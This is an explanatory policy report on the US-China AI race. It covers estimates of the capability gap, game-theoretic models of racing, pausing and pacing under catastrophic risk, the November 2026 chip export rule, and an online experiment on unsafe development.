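Epoch's average of about seven months is the delay between an American model's release and the first Chinese model to match its score on an index that combines many tests. Since 2023 that delay has ranged from 4 to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured a related gap in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It compared closed models, which only their developers can run, with open ones, which anyone can download. The best open models are now mostly Chinese, so this is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

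| Estimate of the gap | What it compares |
|---|---|
| At least 12 months, perhaps 18 or 24 (Trump) | Not specified |
| 6 to 9 months (David Sacks, Trump's former adviser) | American and Chinese AI in general |
| About 7 months on average (Epoch) | Release dates of models with equal test scores |
| About 9 months (ChinaTalk) | The same, plus the time American companies keep models in-house |
| 4 to 8 months (UK AI Security Institute) | Closed and open models from any country |
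| 13 to 14 months (ChinaTalk) | American AI and what China could have built without American help |

Trump's figure is closest to the last of these. It is a poor guide to how soon China will match a given American model, because China gets help from American models and methods. It is more relevant to a pause, since a leader that stopped releasing models would give its follower less of that help.

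Gaps in test scores can be misleading. African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* treats a gap of 7 months, or 2.7 percent in performance, as near parity. But a small difference in scores can mean a long delay if the test's scale is compressed at the top. Seven months is also longer than the delay Amodei called very substantial. The estimates also leave out how many copies of a model each country can run. With about sixteen times China's computing power, the United States could be much further ahead in using AI than in inventing it.

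### When a lead makes a race safer

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where safety equals the lead divided by enmity, a longer lead never makes the leader less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, reaches a less reassuring result. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, each state chooses whether to wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that hurts both states. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk.

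Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −e, where e is enmity and is less than 1. Suppose the two states are level and both wait. Each then has an even chance of losing, so its expected payoff is −e/2. If one deploys early, its attempt has some chance, a, of ending the race, in either victory or disaster. That saves it an expected loss of a × e/2 but exposes it to a chance of disaster, d. Both states therefore wait as long as d is at least a × e/2. If an attempt would end the race 20 percent of the time and enmity is 0.5, they wait when the risk of disaster is 5 percent or more. If enmity is 0.9, they wait only when the risk is 9 percent or more.

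Deploying is more dangerous for the state that is behind, because it barely understands its best technology. It waits if that technology would rarely work or if it doesn't greatly mind losing. But if enmity is high and the technology has a reasonable chance of working, it takes the risk, since it will probably lose otherwise. The leader may then deploy early as well, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. In these conditions the race becomes safer if the state that is behind catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance with a version it understands better.

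A lead over a hostile rival is therefore safest when it is so long that the rival gives up. A moderate lead can be less safe than no lead, and seven months may well count as moderate. The model can't be used to determine whether it does, because its creators did not estimate it from data on real states. They also caution against using it to justify widening or narrowing a gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity never makes a race safer.

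That result complicates the premise that the rival would misuse its victory. If the premise is true, the United States has good reason to fear losing. But if each government believes this of the other, enmity is high on both sides, and the race becomes more dangerous whoever leads. Aschenbrenner fears Chinese domination, and the Chinese experts who regard American calls for a slowdown as containment similarly distrust the United States. This doesn't show that the two governments would use superintelligence equally badly. The difference between them could be large enough to justify a more dangerous race, but anyone arguing for staying ahead has to weigh that danger against the benefits.

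In the model, time spent on safety can also raise the chance of disaster if the research only partly succeeds. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states avoid the most powerful version when each use carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. When the risk falls below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting the risk from 22 to 16 percent therefore raises the overall chance of disaster from roughly 4 to 17 percent. Further improvements make the race safer, and at high enmity research is more likely to help from the start, because states would have deployed the technology anyway. A government that plans to use its lead for safety research therefore needs enough time to finish the work and the discipline not to deploy before it is done.

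African Futures and Innovation goes further and argues that parity is probably a prerequisite for governing AI. It points out that a state used nuclear weapons only when no other state had them, and that arms control followed once the Soviet Union reached parity. The timing fits this argument poorly, because the United States was still far ahead in intercontinental missiles in 1961, yet both sides drew back from war over Cuba the following year. The Soviet Union could already do terrible damage without parity. If AI follows the same pattern, a state that is behind may need only enough capability to deter an attack.

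### Using chips to keep the lead

Export controls appeal to people who want one state to stay ahead because they slow the follower without slowing the leader. American companies design most of the best chips, which developers need to train frontier models and run them for customers. Chinese developers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer users.

Under the early controls, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. On 16 November 2026, the US government released a rule to close this gap. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies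 from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's maximum computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of such chips, so the rule covers projects far below the frontier. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

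Under the rule, a foreign data centre needs permission to rent restricted amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, even if it already has the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American companies. It took effect on 19 November.

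This gives Washington power to set terms, but that power comes from its position in the chip supply chain. Having the best model would not by itself let a government control what a data centre in Malaysia may rent out. China trails in models but has comparable leverage through critical minerals. The claim that "whoever leads sets the terms" may therefore apply much more to chips and minerals than to models' test scores.

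The rule also shows how hard it is for a government to follow a single strategy. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations. Its announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and that it was issued at their direction. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), read this as a sign of disagreement within the government. In Shenzhen, Trump distinguished between the most sophisticated chips and less advanced ones that he still wanted American companies to sell.

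Critics object that the controls make China more hostile and more determined to build its own chips. Events in November partly support them. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that China needed to stop a "spiral" of export controls. Yet Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome days after the rule appeared, and the two sides still promised to cooperate on AI. China may have been restrained because it had more to lose, or because it blamed officials other than Trump. One summit is too little evidence to tell whether the controls have changed how China will behave over several years.

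In the framework of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the controls make the follower less capable, which discourages it from gambling if the controls work well enough. But they may also increase enmity, which encourages it to gamble. The worst result would be a rule that angers China without preventing it from reaching the frontier.

### Whether there is a race at all

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that talk of a two-state race to superintelligence misdescribes Chinese policy and helps to create such a race. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits his account. Its main targets are for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government that wanted above all to reach superintelligence first would presumably have chosen different targets.

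*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a similar charge against *Situational Awareness*, arguing that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. If American officials say that the winner will dominate the loser, Chinese officials have a reason to prepare for that, whatever they believed before. Their preparations then look like proof that the Americans were right.

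A race can also outlast the reason for starting it. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany would build one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project continued, and the United States tested a bomb that July. The example is imperfect because the United States was still at war with Japan.

Supporters of the race can reasonably answer that although Chinese policy may be about applications, some Chinese companies say openly that they want superintelligence. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. DeepSeek has long said that it aims for AGI. If such a company got close, the Chinese government could take advantage of a race it had not planned. Knowing how a race began also doesn't show a government how to leave it. Even if American rhetoric created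 Chinese fears, withdrawing the rhetoric might not remove them.

A company's ambition is weaker evidence that China is racing than a state programme would be. Executives have commercial reasons to promise superintelligence, such as attracting investors and staff. A secret state programme could exist, but the case for racing needs some positive evidence of one, because there would also be no evidence if China were not racing.

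### Whether coming first is decisive

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a great power's rise depends on how well it spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through its whole economy. He doubts that it depends on inventing the technology first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine-making methods across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in several areas of electronics but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely. In both cases, the United States had a broad base of ordinary engineers who could put the technology to use.

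On this view, a country that develops a model seven months before its rival gains little if the rival uses equivalent models in more factories, hospitals and government offices. Ding's argument still leaves a reason to restrict chips. Spreading AI through an economy requires enormous computing power, so chip controls might slow Chinese adoption even if they failed to slow invention.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, addresses the military version of the claim. They question whether winning would bring complete domination over the losers, and warn that racing could make nuclear war more likely and leave too little time for safety research. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explains why a nuclear-armed loser would be hard to dominate. The winner would need to destroy or disable nearly all the loser's weapons at once, or build a near-perfect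 defence. The loser could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways of delivering a bomb. The winner could not test its plan in realistic conditions before risking its own cities on it.

If Fearon is right, there are limits to what even a very large lead could achieve, but a lead would still have value. A state can lose markets, allies and influence without being invaded. Many countries have no nuclear weapons, so the leading state might dominate them even if it could not dominate its main rival. A government might also wrongly believe that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, and act on that belief.

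The most serious challenge to these sceptics is the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. Past technologies spread over decades, which gave followers time to learn. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader is seven months ahead when its AI systems begin to do research five times as fast as people. When the follower reaches the same point seven months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken people 35 months. The follower is still seven months behind, but the gap in capability is five times as large. If research keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing. Ding's cases contain nothing comparable, because people had to invent each improvement to machine tools and electricity.

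However, faster research would face several obstacles before it became a decisive advantage. Experiments need computing power, so an AI system that produced ideas faster than its chips could test them would have to wait. A follower can steal a model much faster than it can develop one, and Brundage thinks American companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers. Factories, weapons and supply chains also take time to build. If progress slowed after the burst, the follower could catch up before the leader had turned better software into power.

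### What evidence would settle the question

Coming first would look decisive if a lead began to help the leader pull further ahead. Epoch finds that Chinese models trail by seven months on average. That figure alone would not reveal such a change, because the lag could stay at seven months while the gap in capability grew from one release to the next. A growing gap would suggest that the leader's AI was accelerating its research.

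The November chip rule provides another test. If the gap grows over the next two years, Chinese developers were relying on access to chips, and a government can protect a lead. If the gap stays the same, theft, distillation or homegrown chips probably make up for the lost access. Either result would be easier to interpret if researchers also tracked smuggling and China's own chip production.

Evidence about what happens after rivals catch up would help assess Ding's argument. Early arrival would have lasting value if the first company or country to have a new capability still held most of its market, or most of its productivity gain, a year after rivals had the same capability, but not if customers switched and the gains spread. So far, AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, which is evidence against a lasting advantage at present levels of capability but is weak evidence about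 systems that can do research by themselves.

The military claim is the hardest to test, because a state that found a way to disable a rival's nuclear weapons would keep it secret. Outside experts could look for partial signs, such as AI reliably tracking missile submarines in exercises or breaking into command systems isolated from outside networks. A rival that suddenly dispersed its weapons or rebuilt its command systems would show that it took the threat seriously, although it might be mistaken.

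## The view that rival states have their own reasons to stop together

If a superintelligent system that nobody could control would ruin its builder along with everyone else, each state has a self-interested reason to stop, as long as its rival stops too. On this view, states keep racing because they mistrust each other: both would prefer a joint halt, but neither wants to halt alone.

Some company leaders say they would favor a joint pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These statements are weak evidence of what either man would do, since nobody was offering them such a pause.

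### How the case for racing makes racing dangerous

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) begins from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to build superintelligence first: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The paper does not defend either assumption. It argues that anyone who holds both should be afraid to race, because if both are true, a race would risk war, a loss of control and a concentration of power at home.

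An advantage is decisive only if it overcomes nuclear deterrence, so China would expect a completed American system to leave it defenceless. This creates a risk of war, because China could prevent that outcome only by acting earlier, for instance by attacking data centres or chip factories. It might hope that a cyberattack or a conventional strike would not lead to nuclear war. The United States could not easily hide the project, because outsiders can observe data centres, energy use and supply chains. Better security might stop Chinese spies from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but if it did, China would have more reason to attack. China might hold off if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety.

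The same assumptions imply that a loss of control would be more serious, since a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman think a loss of control would also be more likely. A decisive advantage requires very fast improvement, because slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up. That speed leaves researchers little time to develop control methods for much stronger systems. Even a system that obeyed its operators would give them the same advantage over their own country that the country had over its rivals. A small group in a company or security agency could then seize power, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

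Someone who expects AI to bring only ordinary economic and military gains has no reason to accept this argument, but also has less reason to race for superintelligence. The danger to democracy probably restrains governments less than the other two dangers do. A leader who expects to control the AI may welcome the extra power, and China is not a liberal democracy.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a paper from October 2026, expresses less certainty about the risk of war. Politicians have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They might still take the risk, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A government that doesn't take superintelligence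 seriously has little reason to attack its rival, but it will also underestimate the danger of losing control of it, and so has little reason to stop AI development.

The paper also proposes that rival states share what they learn about keeping control of superintelligent systems. Each has a reason to do so even without trust, because no state gains if its rival loses control of such a system. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety research is less straightforward, because some of it also makes models more useful and would help a rival compete.

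### A simplified example

Whether these dangers outweigh the temptation to race depends on how large they are. In a simplified example with illustrative figures, two equally capable states each choose to race or to pause. Each values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −C, whoever causes it. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and a state that races alone always wins. Pausing means developing slowly enough to be completely safe, so if both pause, each has an even chance of an eventual safe win.

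| Choices | Expected value to a state | If C = 1 | If C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| It races alone | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| It pauses alone | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.60 |

When C is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival pauses, a state gets 0.70 from racing and 0.50 from pausing. If its rival races, it gets 0.275 from racing and −0.15 from pausing. So each state races, although both would be better off if both paused.

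When C is 4, the states are in a trust dilemma. Racing against a rival that pauses is now worth only 0.25, less than the 0.5 from a joint pause, so a state that expects its rival to pause will pause too. The two payoffs are equal when 0.85 − 0.15C = 0.5, or when C is about 2.33. Both states racing remains an equilibrium however large C is, because a state that pauses alone loses the race and still faces the 15 percent risk.

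C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing safely, so it depends on how bad a government thinks defeat would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, much as some Americans in the Cold War said "better dead than red". For an official who thinks defeat is as bad as a catastrophe, C is 0, and racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

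The threat of war could make restraint easier. Suppose C is 1 and a state racing alone also risks provoking a war as bad as losing control. Once the risk of war passes about 12 percent, racing alone is worth less than a joint pause. So if Katzke and Futerman are right about preventive attacks, the states could be in a trust dilemma even at a fairly low C.

In a trust dilemma, whether a state should pause depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. When C is 4, pausing is the better choice if the state thinks that likelihood is at least 63 percent. When C is 10, 27 percent is enough. Because a state needs less confidence when the danger is greater, Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance don't have to be perfect.

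Their own figures show that how confident a state must be in its rival before it holds back depends heavily on the values assumed. In their illustration of a trust dilemma, joint restraint is worth 10, joint racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0. A state should then cooperate if it is at least 11 percent confident that its rival will too. In another of their examples, the American government sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds superintelligence even though it is 80 percent confident that China would not. The examples differ because joint restraint brings large benefits in the first, while in the second the government counts only threats to its survival.

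Both governments also have to believe the danger is great. If C is 4 for one and 1 for the other, the less worried government races whatever its rival does. The more worried government then does better by racing too, because racing is worth −0.175 to it and pausing alone is worth −0.60. More trust would not change this, because the worried government is already right about what its rival will do.

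### Unequal rivals and the part played by luck

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study a fuller version of this game with the same 15 percent risk. Besides the cost of losing control, C, they vary how far the frontrunner leads the laggard (the capability gap), how much better a safe win is than a safe loss (the winner's advantage), and how uncertain the outcome is. The winner's advantage runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the loser gets nothing.

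They describe the uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the states always wins, so the uncertainty measures how much luck affects which state wins. It is the reverse of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on the capability scale. When uncertainty is 0.1, that gain raises its chance of beating an equally capable rival from 50 to 82 percent.

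These four variables combine to produce four "worlds". In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both states to race. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are equilibria. In Safe Harmony, the only equilibrium is for both to pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The table shows the values of C that produce each world, calculated from the formulas in the paper's appendix. The winner's advantage is 1 and uncertainty is 0.1 unless a row gives a different value.

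| Case | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| Capability gap of 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| Capability gap of 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| Equal states, winner's advantage of 0.7 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Never | Above 5.9 |
| Equal states, uncertainty of 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Never | Above 2.2 |

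Safe Harmony does not occur in the simplified example, where a state never does better by pausing while its rival races. It exists here because a cautious state can still win by luck, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. When C is large enough, a state prefers that chance to a better chance of a dangerous win. As uncertainty falls towards zero, the chance disappears, and a joint pause between equal states becomes an equilibrium only once C reaches 2.33, as in the simplified example.

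Subversion requires a fairly large gap. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and C is 2. The laggard wins 12 percent of the time if both states make the same choice, but 38 percent if it races while the frontrunner pauses, so it races. The frontrunner still prefers to pause, because it will probably win anyway and its win would then be safe. Its caution reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to less than 6, even though the laggard never cooperates. A government that is well ahead and seriously worried about losing control might therefore slow down without an agreement.

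Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to race is greatest when the states are almost equal. Their formulas only partly support this. A race can persist at the highest values of C, up to 8.9, when the states are exactly equal. But a joint pause is easier to stabilize between equal states than between states with a small gap, because a state that is slightly behind has more to gain by racing. With a gap of about 0.13, a joint pause becomes possible only when C passes 3.1. Nobody has converted the American lead of several months into this scale, so the model can't show which of these cases applies to the United States and China.

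A joint pause becomes possible at a lower C when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater. In every case, the cost that matters is the one governments perceive. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived cost is rising because of expert warnings, opinion polls and new safety institutes. Even if it is, the model cannot show whether the two governments are near the threshold, because nobody has measured C for either of them.

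The model's "moratorium" is also less demanding than the name suggests. As in the simplified example, states that pause later develop superintelligence safely, and one of them wins. The model therefore supports a slow, careful race more directly than a permanent ban, under which neither side would win anything.

### Keeping pace with safety

In these games each state decides once, without seeing what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, models two competitors that can watch each other and change speed at any time. The competitors are firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

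Each competitor's capability grows at the speed it chooses, up to a maximum. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety researchers and institutions can cope with, rises steadily but more slowly than that maximum. There is no risk while the more advanced competitor stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both competitors risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk may increase with the distance above the threshold. If they stop, the risk continues until the threshold catches up. Competitors that pace themselves stay at the threshold and advance as fast as it rises.

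As an invented example, suppose developing at full speed raises a competitor's profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Each competitor's profits grow by 5 percent a year if both pace themselves and by 10 percent if both race, a difference of 5 percentage points. A hazard below 5 percent a year does not outweigh that gain, so racing is then an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.

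When the hazard is between 5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both competitors would be better off pacing, but neither can make both pace by slowing down alone if its rival is determined to race. A leader that tries may lose little. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race after all, earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. The hazard in that case is near the top of the 5 to 10 percent range, and the loss would be greater at a lower hazard.

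When the hazard is above 10 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. A competitor that was ahead would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that never slowed, because it alone determines how far the frontier is above the safety threshold. Its growth would fall from 20 to 10 percent, but it would avoid a hazard of more than 10 percent. Faster safety progress lowers both limits. If safety advanced at 90 percent of full speed, they would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 1 and 2 percent.

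Pacing can be better for both states than racing without being an equilibrium. In the simplified example, a joint pause is better than a joint race at any C, but it is not stable until C reaches 2.33, because below that a state can gain by racing alone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing is an equilibrium exactly when it is better than racing, provided the competitors start level on the safety threshold and see each other's progress immediately. A competitor that speeds up cannot race alone for long, because its rival sees this and can race too, so it has to choose between pacing and a joint race.

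When competitors can hide their progress, pacing may again leave them better off than racing without being an equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's extension of the model, each system stays private for a fixed time before deployment, so a competitor can build up a lead before its rival reacts. With the invented figures, competitors do better by pacing than by racing at any hazard above 5 percent. But at a hazard of 6 percent, pacing is an equilibrium only if systems stay private for less than about ten and a half months. The limit is about six years at 9 percent, and there is no limit above 10 percent. When progress is hidden, joint racing is also an equilibrium at any hazard, though by a weaker test that doesn't require each competitor's plan to make sense after every possible turn of events.

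Even competitors that see everything can start too late. While they wait for safety to catch up, the hazard stays the same and their profits don't grow. When they are level and the hazard is 9 percent, waiting is better than racing on only if safety will catch up within about 15 months. At 6 percent, the limit is four and a half months. If safety will take longer than that, they race on, even though they would have paced themselves if they had started at the threshold.

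In the model, safety advances by itself at a constant speed. That assumption is doubtful if researchers have to study stronger AI models to learn how to control them, as Amodei argues. Some of the time gained by pacing would then be less useful than it is in the model.

### When nobody can restart

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a competitor can punish a rival for racing by speeding up again. A state that had dismissed its researchers and dismantled its data centres might not be able to do that. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, from July 2026, examines this case. Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Only advancing is dangerous, as if disaster struck at some unknown level of capability, so once both firms have stopped, they can keep using what they have built without further risk.

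One firm's decision to stop can still lead the other to stop. Further progress becomes less profitable relative to its danger, and eventually a firm would rather stop even if its rival had already stopped and could never catch up. When both firms reach that point, either can stop knowing that the other will see it and stop too. Competition therefore cannot push the frontier beyond that point. The frontier also cannot stop short of the level a monopolist would choose.

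As an invented example, suppose each extra month of development carries a 1 percent chance of disaster and at first raises a firm's profits by 4 percent. That gain shrinks by 0.2 percentage points a month if the other firm never develops anything, and by 0.1 points if the other firm keeps level. A firm whose rival never started would stop after 15 months, when the gain had fallen to 1 percent. Two active rivals would stop somewhere between 15 and 30 months, with a total chance of disaster between 14 and 26 percent. If the rival's progress didn't affect the gain, two active rivals would also stop after 15 months, and competition would add no danger.

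This reassuring result requires each firm to see immediately when the other stops, and to be sure that the other is rational. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, racing forever, which is certain to end in disaster, can become an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival will never stop, whatever the danger. If that suspicion is strong enough, two rational firms always race until there is a disaster. If it is moderate, they might stop immediately or race to disaster. If it is weak, there is little chance that they race forever.

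Faster news of whether a rival has stopped does not always help, because a firm then loses less by carrying on until it has proof. If both firms wait for proof, neither stops. For a moderate level of suspicion, somewhat better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and much better monitoring can restore it.

### A danger that cancels out

The strongest objection to the hope for joint restraint is that the risk of a shared catastrophe may not affect the decision to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, makes this argument about two states close to deploying AGI. The leader deploys first, pays the cost of deployment and wins most or all of the prize, leaving the rest to the follower. If the system escapes control, both suffer the same loss.

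Suppose, with invented figures, that the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the system has an 85 percent chance of being safe. Each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, so both expect to lose 150 from that risk. The leader expects 85 from the prize, minus the 10 and the 150, which comes to −75. The follower gets no prize and expects −150. Leading is better than following by 75, so each state tries to deploy first even at a loss, like the firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

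If the catastrophe does 10,000 in harm instead, leading is worth −1,425 and following −1,500. Leading is still better by 75, because the expected harm from catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows. Tan calls the cases in which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", which in this example begins when a catastrophe does more than 500 in harm. A more harmful catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which deployment makes a state worse off, but it does not make either state less willing to deploy.

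Under nuclear deterrence, a state that does not attack can expect to survive. Attacking risks retaliation, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. In Tan's model, by contrast, waiting gives a state no protection, because its rival's AI system is just as dangerous as its own.

The objection becomes stronger if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a state believes its own system is 85 percent safe and its rival's only 80 percent. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, the advantage of leading rises from 75 to 125, and if the loss would be 10,000, the advantage rises to 575. A worse catastrophe therefore gives the state more reason to race. Both states can reason this way, although they cannot both be right about whose system is safer. Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build AI first has a similar form,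 though he also worries about how they would use a system they controlled.

Sharing the prize discourages states from deploying first more effectively than fear of catastrophe does. If the follower received 45 percent of the prize in the original example, leading would bring 36.75 after the deployment cost of 10, while following would bring 38.25, so neither state would want to deploy first. Tan also suggests making developers liable for the harm they cause, but no court could enforce that against a great power.

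### Why the models disagree

The loss also cancels in the simplified example. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.425 more than pausing, whatever C is. If the rival pauses, the loss does not cancel, because a joint pause removes the danger and racing brings it back. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, and does not consider both states waiting while safety improves. He justifies this by assuming that the race is already under way and that each state expects the other to keep accelerating. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND, in which the states choose before the race begins and a high enough risk makes joint restraint stable.

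The models also differ on whether a state that slows down makes a catastrophe less likely while its rival races.

| Model | Does slowing down alone reduce the danger? | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified example | No | A joint pause becomes stable, but pausing alone never pays |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, because the cautious state may still win | Eventually the only equilibrium is a joint pause |
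| Fudenberg and Koh, with reversible stops | Only if the competitor is ahead | Pacing becomes stable, and racing stops being stable if progress is visible |
| Fudenberg and Koh, with permanent stops | Only if the rival sees it and stops too | Both stop sooner if they can see each other stop |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | No | A costlier catastrophe changes nothing |

Several of these models also make optimistic assumptions about what a pause achieves. In the simplified example, a pause removes all the risk. If a joint pause left a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, C would have to reach 3.75 before the pause became stable, and if it left a 10 percent risk, C would have to reach 8. If the pause left the full 15 percent risk, the loss would cancel out of the comparison and no value of C would be high enough. Safety research that reduces the risk during a pause therefore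 also makes the pause easier to maintain.

The United States and China do not currently fit Tan's assumptions closely, because an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat and so reduce the danger for a time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also doubts that the Chinese government is racing, though the absence of a race would not mean that China has agreed to pause. Tan's assumptions would fit better if both countries neared superintelligence at about the same time and each expected the other to deploy it.

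The models therefore lead to different predictions about a serious but survivable AI disaster. Tan expects such "warning shots" not to slow the race, because the prize for winning would remain. In the simplified example, a disaster that raised both governments' estimates of C from 1 to 4 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. That would make a joint pause possible, but only if each government still believed the other might stop.

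## How competitors behave under pressure: experiments and the companies' record

Models of racing describe what competitors would do if they weighed the prize and the danger correctly. Real people and companies may be more careful or more reckless. Two studies from 2026 tested this with a simple AI race, one using human players and the other language models. The evidence on companies comes from what they have promised to do if a rival is careless, and from the times they have held back.

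### A race for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished. Each played a company racing against one anonymous rival. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

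Unsafe development also earned a player 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did. But at the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same risk. A player who came second faced no risk, and one player's setback did not harm the other.

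These rules make a little unsafe play tempting. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe earns 59 units, while one who makes a single unsafe move wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and so earns 99 units on average. But if both players reason this way in every round, they earn about 7 units each.

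The table compares people's choices from the second round on with the predictions of an evolutionary model in which players copy whoever is doing well. The predictions are for the model's main settings and come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026).

| Maximum risk | Average earnings if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices, people | Unsafe choices, model |
|---|---|---|---|
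| 10% | 61 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 27 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 7 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

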